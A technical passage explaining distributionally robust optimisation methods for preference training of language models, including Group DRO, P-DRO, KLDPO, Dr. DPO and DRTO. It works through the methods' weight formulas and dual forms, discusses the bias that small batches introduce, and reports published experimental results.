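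Knowing the groups can greatly improve accuracy on the worst group. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, ran Group DRO on photographs of faces, where the task was to predict hair colour and blond men made up 0.85% of the training data. Ordinary training reached 95.9% accuracy on average but 40.3% on the worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 89.2% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

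The groups have to be right, though. On a sentiment task where the hard cases were sentences with an unusual opening word, the same update reached 67.7% on the worst group when it used the true groups. With groups found by a topic model, it reached 5.2%, against 2.2% for ordinary training. Better labels are also hard to collect. Michel and colleagues call annotating people's demographic attributes "an expensive and ethically fraught endeavour".

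Group Robust Preference Optimization (Ramesh et al., 2024) applies this approach to the DPO loss. It needs a group label for each comparison and gives more weight to groups with a higher cumulative loss. The experiments used opinion data with countries as the groups. With these groups, the method covers any change in the mix of countries, including changes that reverse the majority preference on a given pair. It doesn't cover a change of taste within a country unless the training data splits that country's labellers into smaller groups.

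A group's loss can also be high because its members disagree with each other. If their labels on a pair are split evenly, no model can get the average loss on that pair below $\log 2\approx0.693$, and a model reaches that minimum only by favouring neither response. A group with many such pairs keeps a high loss however long training lasts. The adversary therefore keeps increasing that group's weight, and the model learns less from groups whose preferences are consistent.

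### A language model as the adversary

Without group labels, the adversary needs some other compact description of a distribution over texts. A language model provides one, because it assigns a probability to every possible text and has far fewer parameters than there are texts. Michel and colleagues used a language model as the adversary in parametric distributionally robust optimisation (P-DRO). They worked on classification tasks, where each example is a sentence $x$ with a label $y$, so the adversary $q_\psi(x,y)$ assigns a probability to the pair. A preference comparison would fit the same format, with the prompt and both responses as the text.

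The importance weights in the model's step require each example's probability under the data distribution, which nobody knows. So before training begins, they fit a copy of the adversary, $q_{\psi_0}$, to the data by ordinary language modelling and use its probabilities instead. The model then minimises the average of

$$\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y;\theta)$$

over a batch. The adversary starts out identical to $q_{\psi_0}$, so all the weights are 1 at first and the first step is an ordinary training step.

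The adversary's step needed larger changes. It should raise the expected loss under $q_\psi$ while keeping the KL divergence from the data distribution $p$ within a limit. Projecting a neural network back inside that limit is too hard, so Michel and colleagues replace the limit with a charge of $\tau$ for each unit of divergence. This is a Lagrangian relaxation, and $\tau$ is the temperature. If we treat $q_{\psi_0}$ as an accurate copy of $p$, as they in effect do, the new objective can be rewritten as

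$$\mathbb E_{q_\psi}[\ell]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)=-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)+\tau\log Z,\qquad q^*=\frac{p\,e^{\ell/\tau}}{Z},$$

where $Z=\mathbb E_p[e^{\ell/\tau}]$ makes $q^*$ sum to one. The last term doesn't depend on $\psi$. So the adversary's task is now to imitate $q^*$, a version of the data distribution in which examples with a high loss are more common.

Two obstacles remain. The expectation is still under $q_\psi$, the distribution that is changing. The usual gradient estimate for this situation draws texts from $q_\psi$ and multiplies each loss by the gradient of the text's log-probability, and it is very noisy. Computing $q^*$ for a newly written text would also require the unknown $p$. Michel and colleagues get around both by reversing the divergence and minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$ instead. Up to a constant, this equals

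$$-\frac1Z\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[e^{\ell(x,y;\theta)/\tau}\log q_\psi(x,y)\big].$$

This expectation is under $p$, so real examples can estimate it. The adversary's step becomes ordinary language-model training on the dataset, with extra weight on the examples that the classifier gets wrong. (They estimate $Z$ from the last few batches.)

Reversing the KL divergence matters when a language model can't match $q^*$ exactly. Minimising the original version tends to concentrate the model on one part of $q^*$, while minimising the reversed version tends to spread it over the whole. The paper calls the substitution "a rather crude approximation". With the divergence reversed, the two players also no longer lower and raise the same quantity, so we can't use results about min-max games to predict where the training will end up.

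A small experiment on 10,000 points in the plane shows how much the changes helped. The points came from two domains, one 50 times as common as the other, with different boundaries between the classes. The classifier was a logistic regression. The adversary was a Gaussian distribution with a fixed width, so its parameter vector was the two coordinates of its centre. The projection is easy here because limiting the KL divergence between two Gaussians of the same width means limiting the distance between their centres. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs, with standard deviations.

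| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.66 ± 0.10 | 49.75 ± 0.05 |
| Plain min-max, no constraint | 49.97 ± 0.10 | 49.85 ± 0.10 |
| Min-max with KL constraint | 76.63 ± 9.93 | 58.41 ± 9.25 |
| Relaxed and reversed adversary loss | 76.97 ± 0.43 | 64.32 ± 1.31 |

The plain version diverged every time and left a classifier no better than guessing. It isn't a fair test of the min-max objective, though, because an adversary without a constraint isn't confined to an uncertainty set. The constrained version, which is a better test, improved the worst domain on average, but its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of more than nine points. The new adversary loss gave a better and far steadier result. Because that version combines the relaxation with the reversal, the experiment can't separate their effects.

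Michel and colleagues then built a harder task, BiasedSST, from movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones. A classifier can do well on average by relying on this opening, but it will then fail on positive sentences that have it and negative ones that don't. Of the methods below, only Group DRO used the group labels in training.

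| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.15 ± 0.97 | 95.09 ± 0.16 |
| Exact KL worst case within each batch | 28.11 ± 2.16 | 92.45 ± 1.55 |
| P-DRO | 34.98 ± 9.39 | 84.21 ± 2.11 |
| P-DRO with a weaker language model | 43.68 ± 4.93 | 86.58 ± 1.77 |
| Group DRO with the true groups | 67.71 ± 3.03 | 77.91 ± 4.49 |

P-DRO's gain over exact reweighting is smaller than its standard deviation over five runs, and its average accuracy is eight points lower. In the fourth row, the classifier trained against the weaker language model performed better, even though that model's perplexity was more than four times as high. This suggests that an accurate model of the data is not what makes the method work, though with five runs each and different tuning, it doesn't prove that weaker adversaries are better.

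The results on real tweets are more convincing. The task was to detect toxic language, and each group was a combination of a tweet's label and the dialect an automatic classifier had assigned to it. On a dataset of 25,000 tweets, P-DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 69.1% with no loss of average accuracy. On a second dataset of 100,000 tweets, it raised worst-group accuracy from 19.6% to 30.3%, but again with a standard deviation of ten points.

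Choosing when to stop was also difficult. On BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy was zero when P-DRO was stopped at its best average accuracy on held-out data. Michel and colleagues keep the adversaries from earlier in training and choose the classifier that does best against whichever of them is hardest for it. This raised worst-group accuracy to 32.2%. Choosing with knowledge of the groups would have reached 51.0%, so selecting without it lost a good part of the available robustness.

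Michel (2021) names other drawbacks in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, including the extra computation needed for a second generative model and the number of settings to tune. Length would be a further problem for preference data, because the weight $q_\psi/q_{\psi_0}$ is a product over all the tokens in an example. If the two language models differ by an average of 0.01 in log-probability per token, a 20-token sentence gets a weight of about 1.2. A comparison with 1,000 tokens gets about 22,000, which would outweigh the rest of the batch.

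### Learning the weights without a language model

Since the classifier only ever sees reweighted training examples, the adversary doesn't need to be a model of text. It only has to produce a weight. In their 2022 paper, Michel and colleagues therefore replaced the language model with a network that reads an example and outputs a single number $f_\psi(x,y)$. Within each batch, the weight of example $i$ is

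$$r_i=\frac{e^{f_\psi(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f_\psi(x_j,y_j)}}.$$

RP-DRO returns to a single objective for both players, the weighted loss $\sum_i r_i\ell_i$ minus a penalty $\tau\sum_i r_i\log r_i$ for uneven weights. The classifier minimises this objective and the adversary maximises it, using simultaneous gradient steps. It involves no unknown density or reversed divergence, and the weight is no longer a product over tokens. Apart from the choice of network, $\tau$ is the only new setting.

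A learned adversary can evidently replace group labels in some cases but not others. RP-DRO reached 50.7% on the worst group of BiasedSST and 53.5% on that of the larger set of tweets, where Group DRO with the true groups reached 55.2%. On the photographs of faces, RP-DRO reached only 55.8%, compared with 89.2% for Group DRO.

On BiasedSST, RP-DRO tolerated random labels much better than exact reweighting did. When Michel and colleagues gave each training example a 10% chance of a random label, average accuracy fell by about 20 points for the exact methods and about 5 for RP-DRO. The exact worst case depends only on the losses, so a mislabelled example gets a large weight just because the model predicts a different label. A network that computes the weights from the text can't single out mislabelled examples as easily, because random errors have no pattern for it to learn. This matters a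 good deal for preferences, where labellers often disagree and the Bradley-Terry model itself treats each label as partly random.

The advantage disappears if the adversary is optimised too well. In a small experiment with a linear classifier, Michel and colleagues let the adversary take extra ascent steps between the classifier's updates. Worst-group accuracy fell as the number of steps increased, and it fell faster for larger adversaries. Their explanation is that a large network with enough steps approaches the exact worst case and picks out the same noisy examples. Feoktistov and colleagues make a related point about solving the inner problem exactly, noting that early in training a high loss may only mean that the model hasn't learned the example yet.

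This fits badly with Danskin's theorem, which gives the gradient of the robust loss only at the true maximum. By that standard, more ascent steps should help. The experiment suggests that RP-DRO's robustness comes partly from not fully solving the stated problem.

### An adversary that supplies samples

All of these adversaries reweight existing data. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) uses one that produces new examples. It considers decisions under uncertainty, such as how much stock to order. A pretrained generator supplies possible outcomes for the current situation. The adversary is a second generator, which turns random noise $u$ into an outcome $G_\psi(u)$ and can produce as many samples as the algorithm needs.

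Many generators can't report the probability of their own outputs, which rules out a KL limit. Zhang and colleagues use the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that needs only samples. It starts from the transport problem with an added charge for concentrated transport plans:

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_\gamma\Big\{\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\gamma}[c(y,y')]+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,P\otimes Q)\Big\}.$$

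Here $c$ is the cost of moving one outcome to another, and $P\otimes Q$ is the plan that pairs outcomes at random. The penalty makes the result a smooth function of the samples, but it also leaves $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)$ above zero. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)$ and half of $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q)$.

The algorithm draws a batch of outcomes from the pretrained generator and a batch of noise for the adversary, and keeps both fixed. It then repeats these steps:

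1. Raise the expected loss of the adversary's outcomes, minus $\mu$ times the amount by which the divergence exceeds the radius, with several gradient steps on $\psi$.
2. Increase $\mu$ if the divergence is above the radius, and reduce it if it is below.
3. After several rounds of this, take one descent step on the decision, using the average of the gradients from those rounds.

P-DRO's temperature sets a fixed penalty on divergence throughout training, whereas here $\mu$ adjusts until the adversary stays roughly within a chosen radius. The resulting decisions cut the extra cost of stock orders in rare situations by 60%, compared with decisions based on the pretrained generator. In a navigation task with a generator of pedestrian movements, they halved the number of collisions.

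The convergence proof for the whole procedure requires the loss to be convex in the decision, which is reasonable when the decision is a stock order but not when it is the parameters of a language model. A more basic obstacle is that the gradient in step 1 has to pass from the loss through the generated outcome to $\psi$, which it can't do when the outcome is text, because tokens are discrete. An adversary that generates text would have to use the noisy gradient estimates that Michel and colleagues reversed the KL divergence to avoid.

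### The adversary's limits become the uncertainty set

A parameterised adversary can only choose distributions that its parameters can describe, so the parameterisation helps define the uncertainty set. Zhang and colleagues deliberately restrict the set to worst cases that the generator could plausibly produce, and call such a set "generator-faithful". Restricting the adversary through its parameters also protects RP-DRO from label noise.

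In the example with four comparisons, suppose the adversary can still move 0.15 of the total weight, but must give the first two comparisons equal weights and the last two equal weights. Its best choice is 0.175, 0.175, 0.325 and 0.325, which gives an expected loss of 0.98, compared with 1.095 for the unrestricted adversary. A developer who trained against the restricted adversary and reported 0.98 as the robust loss would understate it, because some distributions within the same distance give a higher loss.

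With a neural adversary, gradient ascent may not reach even the restricted maximum. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm generally finds an approximate stationary point and can't certify a global maximum. Apart from sampling error, the loss against a trained adversary is therefore a lower bound on the robust loss, but the guarantee that made the robust objective attractive needs an upper bound.

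Training settings also matter. In P-DRO, the adversary's learning rate probably had more effect on how far the adversary went than $\tau$, the setting meant to control this. At the value of $\tau$ used in most of the experiments, 0.01, a difference of 0.1 in loss changes an example's relative weight in the target $q^*$ by a factor of about 22,000, so $q^*$ puts nearly all its weight on the hardest examples. The adversary presumably never got near $q^*$, because changing $\tau$ a hundredfold barely affected the results. When the stopping point was chosen with knowledge of the groups, the worst-group accuracy P-DRO could reach on BiasedSST stayed between 50.0% and 50.9%. Changing the adversary's learning rate a hundredfold moved it between 38.7% and 50.4% under the same stopping rule. A learning rate can't be interpreted as a distance between populations, so a developer can't use it to work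 out which preference shifts the model is protected against.

Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on whether the high-loss examples are labelling errors or minority preferences. In the example with paired weights, the fourth comparison's weight rises to 1.3 times its original value instead of 1.6 times. If its label was a misclick, the smaller increase is an improvement. If the label came from one of the few labellers who wanted practical advice, the restricted adversary gives less weight to the preference that the robust objective was meant to protect. The loss is 2.0 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

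## Can the worst case be written as a formula when the adversary only reweights the data?

An adversary that only reweights the dataset doesn't need to be trained. For KL and chi-squared uncertainty sets, a formula gives the worst-case weights from the losses and one other number, which a simple search can find.

### The worst-case weights for a KL set

The adversary picks weights $p_1,\dots,p_n$ to make $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$ as large as possible. The weights must sum to one, and their KL divergence from equal weights, $\sum_i p_i\log(np_i)$, must not exceed $\rho$. The Lagrangian combines the objective with both constraints:

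$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i+\lambda\Big(\rho-\sum_i p_i\log(np_i)\Big)+\mu\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\Big).$$

Here $\lambda\ge 0$ is the price of a unit of divergence, and $\mu$ makes the weights sum to one. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ is zero:

$$\ell_i-\lambda\big(\log(np_i)+1\big)-\mu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i=\frac1n\exp\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\mu-\lambda}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The terms $\mu$ and $\lambda$ in the numerator multiply every weight by the same factor, which cancels once the weights sum to one:

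$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}.$$

The radius determines the one remaining unknown, $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the highest losses and gives a large divergence, while a large $\lambda$ keeps the weights nearly equal. The adversary gains by using the full radius, so the right $\lambda$ makes the divergence equal $\rho$, unless the radius is large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on the example with the highest loss. With four examples and no ties, that takes a radius of at least $\log 4\approx1.39$.

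The four comparisons from earlier have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0. At $\lambda=1$ their weights are about 0.10, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.61. These weights give an expected loss of 1.41 and a divergence of 0.30, so the robust loss for a radius of 0.30 is 1.41. At $\lambda=0.1$ the fourth comparison has more than 99.999% of the weight, and the robust loss is almost exactly 2.0.

At $\lambda=2$ the weights are 0.17, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.42, with an expected loss of 1.105 and a divergence of 0.072. The earlier example, which moved 0.15 from the first comparison to the fourth, had a lower expected loss (1.095) and a higher divergence (0.096). Under a KL limit, the adversary does better by spreading the change across all the weights than by taking weight from only one comparison.

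### The dual form

The robust loss also has a dual form, which Xu and colleagues derive for the DPO loss:

$$\max_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb E_{P^\circ}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}.$$

The maximum over distributions has become a minimum over one number, $\lambda$. For the four comparisons and a radius of 0.30, the expression in braces is 1.52 at $\lambda=0.5$, 1.41 at $\lambda=1$ and 1.56 at $\lambda=2$. The lowest of these values, 1.41, matches the robust loss found above.

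Every $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the robust loss, so stopping the search over $\lambda$ early overestimates the worst case, whereas using a learned adversary underestimates it.

The dual form also removes the adversary. Training minimises the same expression over both the model's parameters and $\lambda$, so gradient descent can update them together without the circling that affects alternating descent and ascent steps. The remaining difficulty is that the expression contains the logarithm of an average over the whole dataset, and estimating that logarithm from a small batch introduces bias.

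### What KLDPO does

Xu and colleagues' algorithm for KL sets, KLDPO, uses the formula for the weights and skips the search. The user chooses a temperature $\tau$, which takes the place of $\lambda$ and stays fixed throughout training. Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the DPO loss $\ell_i$ of each example.
2. Give each example a weight proportional to $\exp\big((\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau\big)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss.
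3. Add up the losses multiplied by these weights. This sum is the surrogate.
4. Take a gradient step on the surrogate.

The pseudocode applies these steps to the whole dataset. In the experiments, the algorithm computed the weights within batches of 64 or 128 comparisons.

Fixing $\tau$ instead of $\rho$ lets the effective radius change during training. At the start every example has a loss of $\log 2$, so the weights are equal and the radius is zero at any temperature. As the losses spread out, the same temperature gives more uneven weights. While the weights are close to equal, the radius is roughly the variance of the losses divided by $2\tau^2$, so doubling their standard deviation quadruples the radius.

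The same temperature can therefore let the adversary reweight the data by very different amounts for two models. The second candidate model from the first section had losses of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. At $\tau=1$ its weights have a divergence of only 0.011, compared with 0.30 for the first model. Testing the second model at a radius of 0.30 would require lowering the temperature to about 0.19, which would give a robust loss of 0.99. KLDPO would give 0.90.

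A fixed temperature is still a legitimate choice. As in P-DRO, the adversary then incurs a penalty of $\tau$ per unit of divergence, and the maximum of the expected loss minus this penalty is $\tau\log\mathbb E_{P^\circ}[e^{\ell/\tau}]$. If training settles at a point where the gradient of this expression is zero, the gradient of the robust loss is also zero there, at the radius given by the final weights. But the developer learns that radius only at the end, and so can't choose in advance which preference shifts to cover. Xu and colleagues' statistical guarantee for KL sets applies to the minimiser at a fixed radius, whereas KLDPO fixes the temperature.

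### Two details that the pseudocode leaves open

Subtracting the average loss in the second step multiplies every weight by the same factor, $e^{-\bar\ell/\tau}$, so it has no effect if the weights are then rescaled to sum to one. Sahu and Wells include the rescaling as a separate line in their version of the algorithm. Xu and colleagues imply it by writing that the weights are "proportional to" the exponential, but they don't specify where it happens.

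The average loss comes from their proof that $-\mu-\lambda$ in the formula for $p_i$ can't exceed $-\bar\ell$. The algorithm uses this upper bound in place of the exact value, so without rescaling the weights would be too large. For the four comparisons, they would sum to 1.33 at $\tau=1$ and to about 32,000 at $\tau=0.1$. All the weights would be too large by the same factor, so the step would have the right direction but could be far too long unless the optimiser corrected for it.

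Xu and colleagues' implementation notes make the question harder to settle. The notes say that collecting the losses from all the processors, so that $\bar\ell$ covers the full batch, made the weights much less noisy. If the code rescales the weights, a better estimate of $\bar\ell$ can't have reduced the noise. Collecting the losses would still help if the code also used them for the rescaling.

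The other open detail is whether the gradient in the fourth step treats the weights as constants. By Danskin's theorem it should, and the gradient is then $\sum_i p_i\nabla\ell_i$. But the weights depend on the losses, which depend on the model, and automatic differentiation software will follow that dependence unless the programmer blocks it. The gradient then becomes

$$\sum_i p_i\Big(1+\frac{\ell_i-L}{\tau}\Big)\nabla\ell_i,\qquad L=\sum_j p_j\ell_j.$$

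At $\tau=1$, the four comparisons would have coefficients of about $-0.02$, $-0.001$, 0.05 and 0.97 instead of 0.10, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.61. The negative coefficients push the model to do worse on the two pairs it ranks correctly. They arise because the surrogate omits the adversary's divergence penalty, so the model can lower the surrogate by making the losses more equal, which evens out the adversary's weights. The pseudocode is compatible with either version, and the difference could be large at low temperatures.

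### How strong the published temperatures are

Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 0.005 to 5. How strongly a given temperature reweights the data depends on how far apart the losses are, which depends on $\beta$, the DPO setting that multiplies the log-odds between the two responses. They used $\beta=0.1$ for GPT-2, a small model, and $\beta=0.01$ for Meta's Llama models.

Suppose training has shifted the log-odds on one pair by 10 towards the preferred response, or about 0.02 per token for a 500-token response, and has left another pair unchanged. The second pair's loss is higher by 0.38 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 0.049 at $\beta=0.01$. The table shows the ratio of the weight the second pair would get to the weight the first would get.

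| Experiment | $\beta$ | $\tau$ | Weight of the second pair relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixtures of emotions | 0.1 | 0.5 / 1 | 2.1 / 1.5 |
| Llama 1B, mixtures of reward objectives | 0.01 | 1 / 5 | 1.05 / 1.01 |
| Llama 1B, general benchmarks | 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.1 | 2.7 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3B and 8B, general benchmarks | 0.01 | 0.005 / 0.01 | about 17,000 / about 130 |

These settings range from almost no reweighting to nearly ignoring everything but the highest losses. At $\tau=5$, one pair gets twice the weight of another only if their losses differ by about 3.5. With $\beta=0.01$, the loss on a badly ranked pair would exceed the loss on an unchanged pair by that much only if its log-odds had shifted by more than 400. KLDPO should therefore behave almost like ordinary DPO at this setting, and any difference in test scores would be hard to attribute to the adversary.

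At $\tau=0.005$ the concern is the opposite, that a few examples in each batch may have most of the weight, and labelling errors can easily be among them. How serious this is depends on the spread of the losses, and a developer can compute the divergence of the weights at every step with almost no extra computation.

### The chi-squared version

Sahu and Wells add a chi-squared version in DRO-REBEL, their family of robust algorithms. Its dual form is also a minimum over one number, this time a threshold $\eta$. Write $w_i=np_i$ for the importance weights and $(x)_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. For any threshold and any distribution in the set,

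$$\mathbb E_P[\ell]\le\eta+\frac1n\sum_i w_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+\le\eta+\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}.$$

The second step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The average squared importance weight equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, so it is at most $1+\rho$. The best threshold makes the bound exact as long as the radius is too small for the adversary to put all its weight on the highest loss:

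$$\max_{P:\,\chi^2(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{n}\sum_i(\ell_i-\eta)_+^2}\Big\}.$$

Sahu and Wells write $2\rho$ where this formula has $1+\rho$, which doesn't fit their definition of the divergence. With their factor, a radius above 0.5 acts like a radius of $2\rho-1$. Below 0.5, the expression keeps falling as $\eta$ decreases, so it has no minimum. A search confined to the range of the losses would then return the smallest loss for every radius below 0.5, so changing the radius within that range would no longer affect the adversary's weights.

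The worst-case weights are proportional to $(\ell_i-\eta)_+$, so they grow linearly with the loss, whereas KL weights grow exponentially. For the four comparisons and a radius of 0.18, the best threshold is $-0.83$ and the weights are 0.16, 0.19, 0.23 and 0.43. The expected loss is 1.12, again higher than the 1.095 from the simple transfer, which has the same chi-squared divergence. With a radius above about 1.26, the threshold rises past 0.2 and the first comparison gets no weight, which cannot happen with KL weights while $\lambda$ is positive.

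In each round of the algorithm, the current model generates new pairs of responses and a reward model scores them. The algorithm then sorts the losses, finds the threshold by binary search and takes a gradient step. For $n$ examples, sorting and searching take around $n\log n$ operations, far fewer than computing a language model's gradients. The uncertainty set is centred on pairs from the current model, so its centre moves during training even though its radius is fixed.

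### Dr. DPO leans the other way

A method with a very similar name and formula does the reverse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO". Its loss is

$$-\beta'\log\mathbb E_{P^\circ}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big],$$

where $\beta'$ is a temperature, separate from DPO's $\beta$. The minus sign in the exponent makes each example's weight proportional to $e^{-\ell/\beta'}$, so a high loss gives a low weight. The code released for *Dr. DPO* has the same sign.

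The reversal comes from the inner problem, where Wu and colleagues maximise the expected log-likelihood of the labels, which is the negative of the DPO loss. This maximisation selects the distribution on which the model does best. That is a best case under the robust objective, although they call it a worst-case distribution.

The table compares the weights on the four comparisons.

| Method | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0.7 | Loss 2.0 | Expected loss |
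|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=0.18$ | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.12 |
| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

At the default setting of $\beta'=1$, Dr. DPO weights each label in proportion to $e^{-\ell}$, the probability the model gives it. The method therefore relies more on labels that already match the model's predictions.

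That makes sense for mislabelled pairs, the problem Wu and colleagues set out to solve. They randomly reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on it. With 40% of the labels reversed, the model trained with Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.2% for ordinary DPO. GPT-4 judged its responses better than the dataset's chosen ones 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for ordinary DPO. Dr. DPO also did better when no labels were reversed (66.2% against 63.6% on test pairs), which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors already in the data.

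The same weights are a drawback under preference shift. If the fourth comparison came from one of the few labellers who wanted practical advice, then relative to ordinary DPO, Dr. DPO would cut its weight to a quarter and KLDPO would more than double it. Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that they present as a robustness guarantee, but it is an upper bound on the expected log-likelihood, so it only limits how well the model can do on another distribution. A guarantee against preference shift would need a lower bound.

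### Reweighting parts of a response

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies KL and chi-squared sets to spans of the model's own responses. Its method, DRTO, builds on reinforcement learning with a reward for every token. DRTO cuts each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, at places where the model gave the next token a probability below 5%. Such tokens often mark the start of a new step in an argument. Each response starts with the same total weight, divided equally among its spans, and the adversary then reweights the spans.

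A span's loss is the average of the existing reinforcement learning loss over its tokens. When training on a new batch begins, each token's loss is the negative of its advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than the model's usual choice at that point. The adversary therefore gives more weight to spans that went worse than expected.

The KL version keeps the radius fixed at 0.01 and solves the dual form again at every update to find the temperature. This is the step that KLDPO leaves out, and it is clearly affordable: training took 17% longer than with the same method without an adversary, including the work of handling spans. The chi-squared version needs no search. It minimises

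$$\bar L+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma,$$

where $\bar L$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the span losses. Jin and colleagues prove that this is never below the robust loss, and that it equals the robust loss if none of the weights it implies is negative. For the four comparisons and a radius of 0.18, it gives $0.825+0.424\times0.701\approx1.12$, the same value as the search over thresholds. At a radius of 3 it gives 2.04, slightly above the true maximum of 2.0.

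The main results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 10,000 maths problems. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Test | No adversary | KL version | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| The same test in Spanish | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

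Neither version did worse than the baseline on any of these tests, which is encouraging. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 is 22 of 500 problems. The coding results are weaker evidence. The KL version gained 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, but ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached the same score of 40.5%.

When Jin and colleagues reweighted whole responses instead of spans, the chi-squared and KL versions both scored 18.6% on MATH-500. Reweighting spans therefore accounts for 3.8 points of the chi-squared version's 4.4-point gain there, but only 0.2 points of the KL version's 0.8-point gain. The chi-squared version also used a larger radius. For small changes in the weights, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so the KL version's radius of 0.01 corresponds to a chi-squared radius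 of about 0.02, whereas the chi-squared version used 0.1. Its better maths scores may therefore reflect the larger radius instead of a better choice of divergence.

DRTO's uncertainty set also covers a different kind of change from the one in the work-stress example. Reweighting spans changes how much each part of a response counts in training, but the reward model stays the same. If future users want practical advice and the reward model gives higher scores to comforting responses, no set of span weights will correct that mismatch.

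## Why does a small batch give a biased gradient of the robust loss?

The formulas for the worst-case weights use the loss of every example in the dataset. Computing all of those losses at every step is too slow, so algorithms apply the formulas to a random batch. In ordinary DPO, the expected value of the average loss over a random batch is the average loss over the dataset. The same is true of the gradients, so the batch gradient is unbiased and its errors tend to cancel over many steps.

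The robust loss doesn't have this property because it is not an average over examples. Suppose the four comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 2.0, and a KL adversary has a fixed temperature of 1. The maximum expected loss minus penalty that the adversary can reach is $\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell}]$, which is 1.11 for the four comparisons. Across the six possible batches of two, the average loss has a mean of 0.825, the same as for the full dataset. But $\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell}]$ ranges from 0.30 to 1.55 across these batches, with a mean of only 0.97.

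The batch value is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, so for a batch of $m$ examples

$$\mathbb E\Big[\lambda\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big]\ \le\ \lambda\log\mathbb E\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big]=\lambda\log\mathbb E_{P^\circ}\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big].$$

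The two sides are equal only if every batch has the same average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. A fixed radius adds a second source of bias, because the dual form also minimises over $\lambda$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ for each batch separately makes the average of the batch objectives lower than using a single $\lambda$ for all of them. Levy and colleagues trace the bias for a family of divergence sets to this exchange of a minimum and an average.

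The same result follows because the adversary can only reweight the $m$ examples in each batch. Averaging its choices over all possible batches gives a distribution over the whole dataset that the full adversary could also have chosen, but the full adversary usually has a better choice. The batch size also limits the importance weights, whatever the radius or temperature. An example can receive at most all the weight in its batch, so its probability under the averaged distribution can grow by a factor of at most $m$.

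### What happens to rare high losses

Suppose 1% of comparisons have a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss of 0, and the temperature is again 1. Over all the data, $\log\mathbb E[e^{\ell}]=\log(0.99+0.01\,e^5)\approx0.91$. A batch of 8 contains no high-loss comparison 92% of the time, and its value is then 0. About 7% of the time it contains one, and its value is 2.97. The average over all batches is about 0.23.

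The gradient is also biased. The exact worst case gives the rare comparisons 60% of the total weight, but small batches give them much less.

| Batch size | Average of the batch value | Average weight on the rare comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.23 | 7% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 64 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 128 | 0.76 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 58% |
| All the data | 0.91 | 60% |

Batches of 8 can raise the rare comparisons' influence to at most eight times the original 1%, and they nearly reach that cap. This is far more influence than ordinary DPO gives those comparisons, but only about an eighth of what the robust objective requires.

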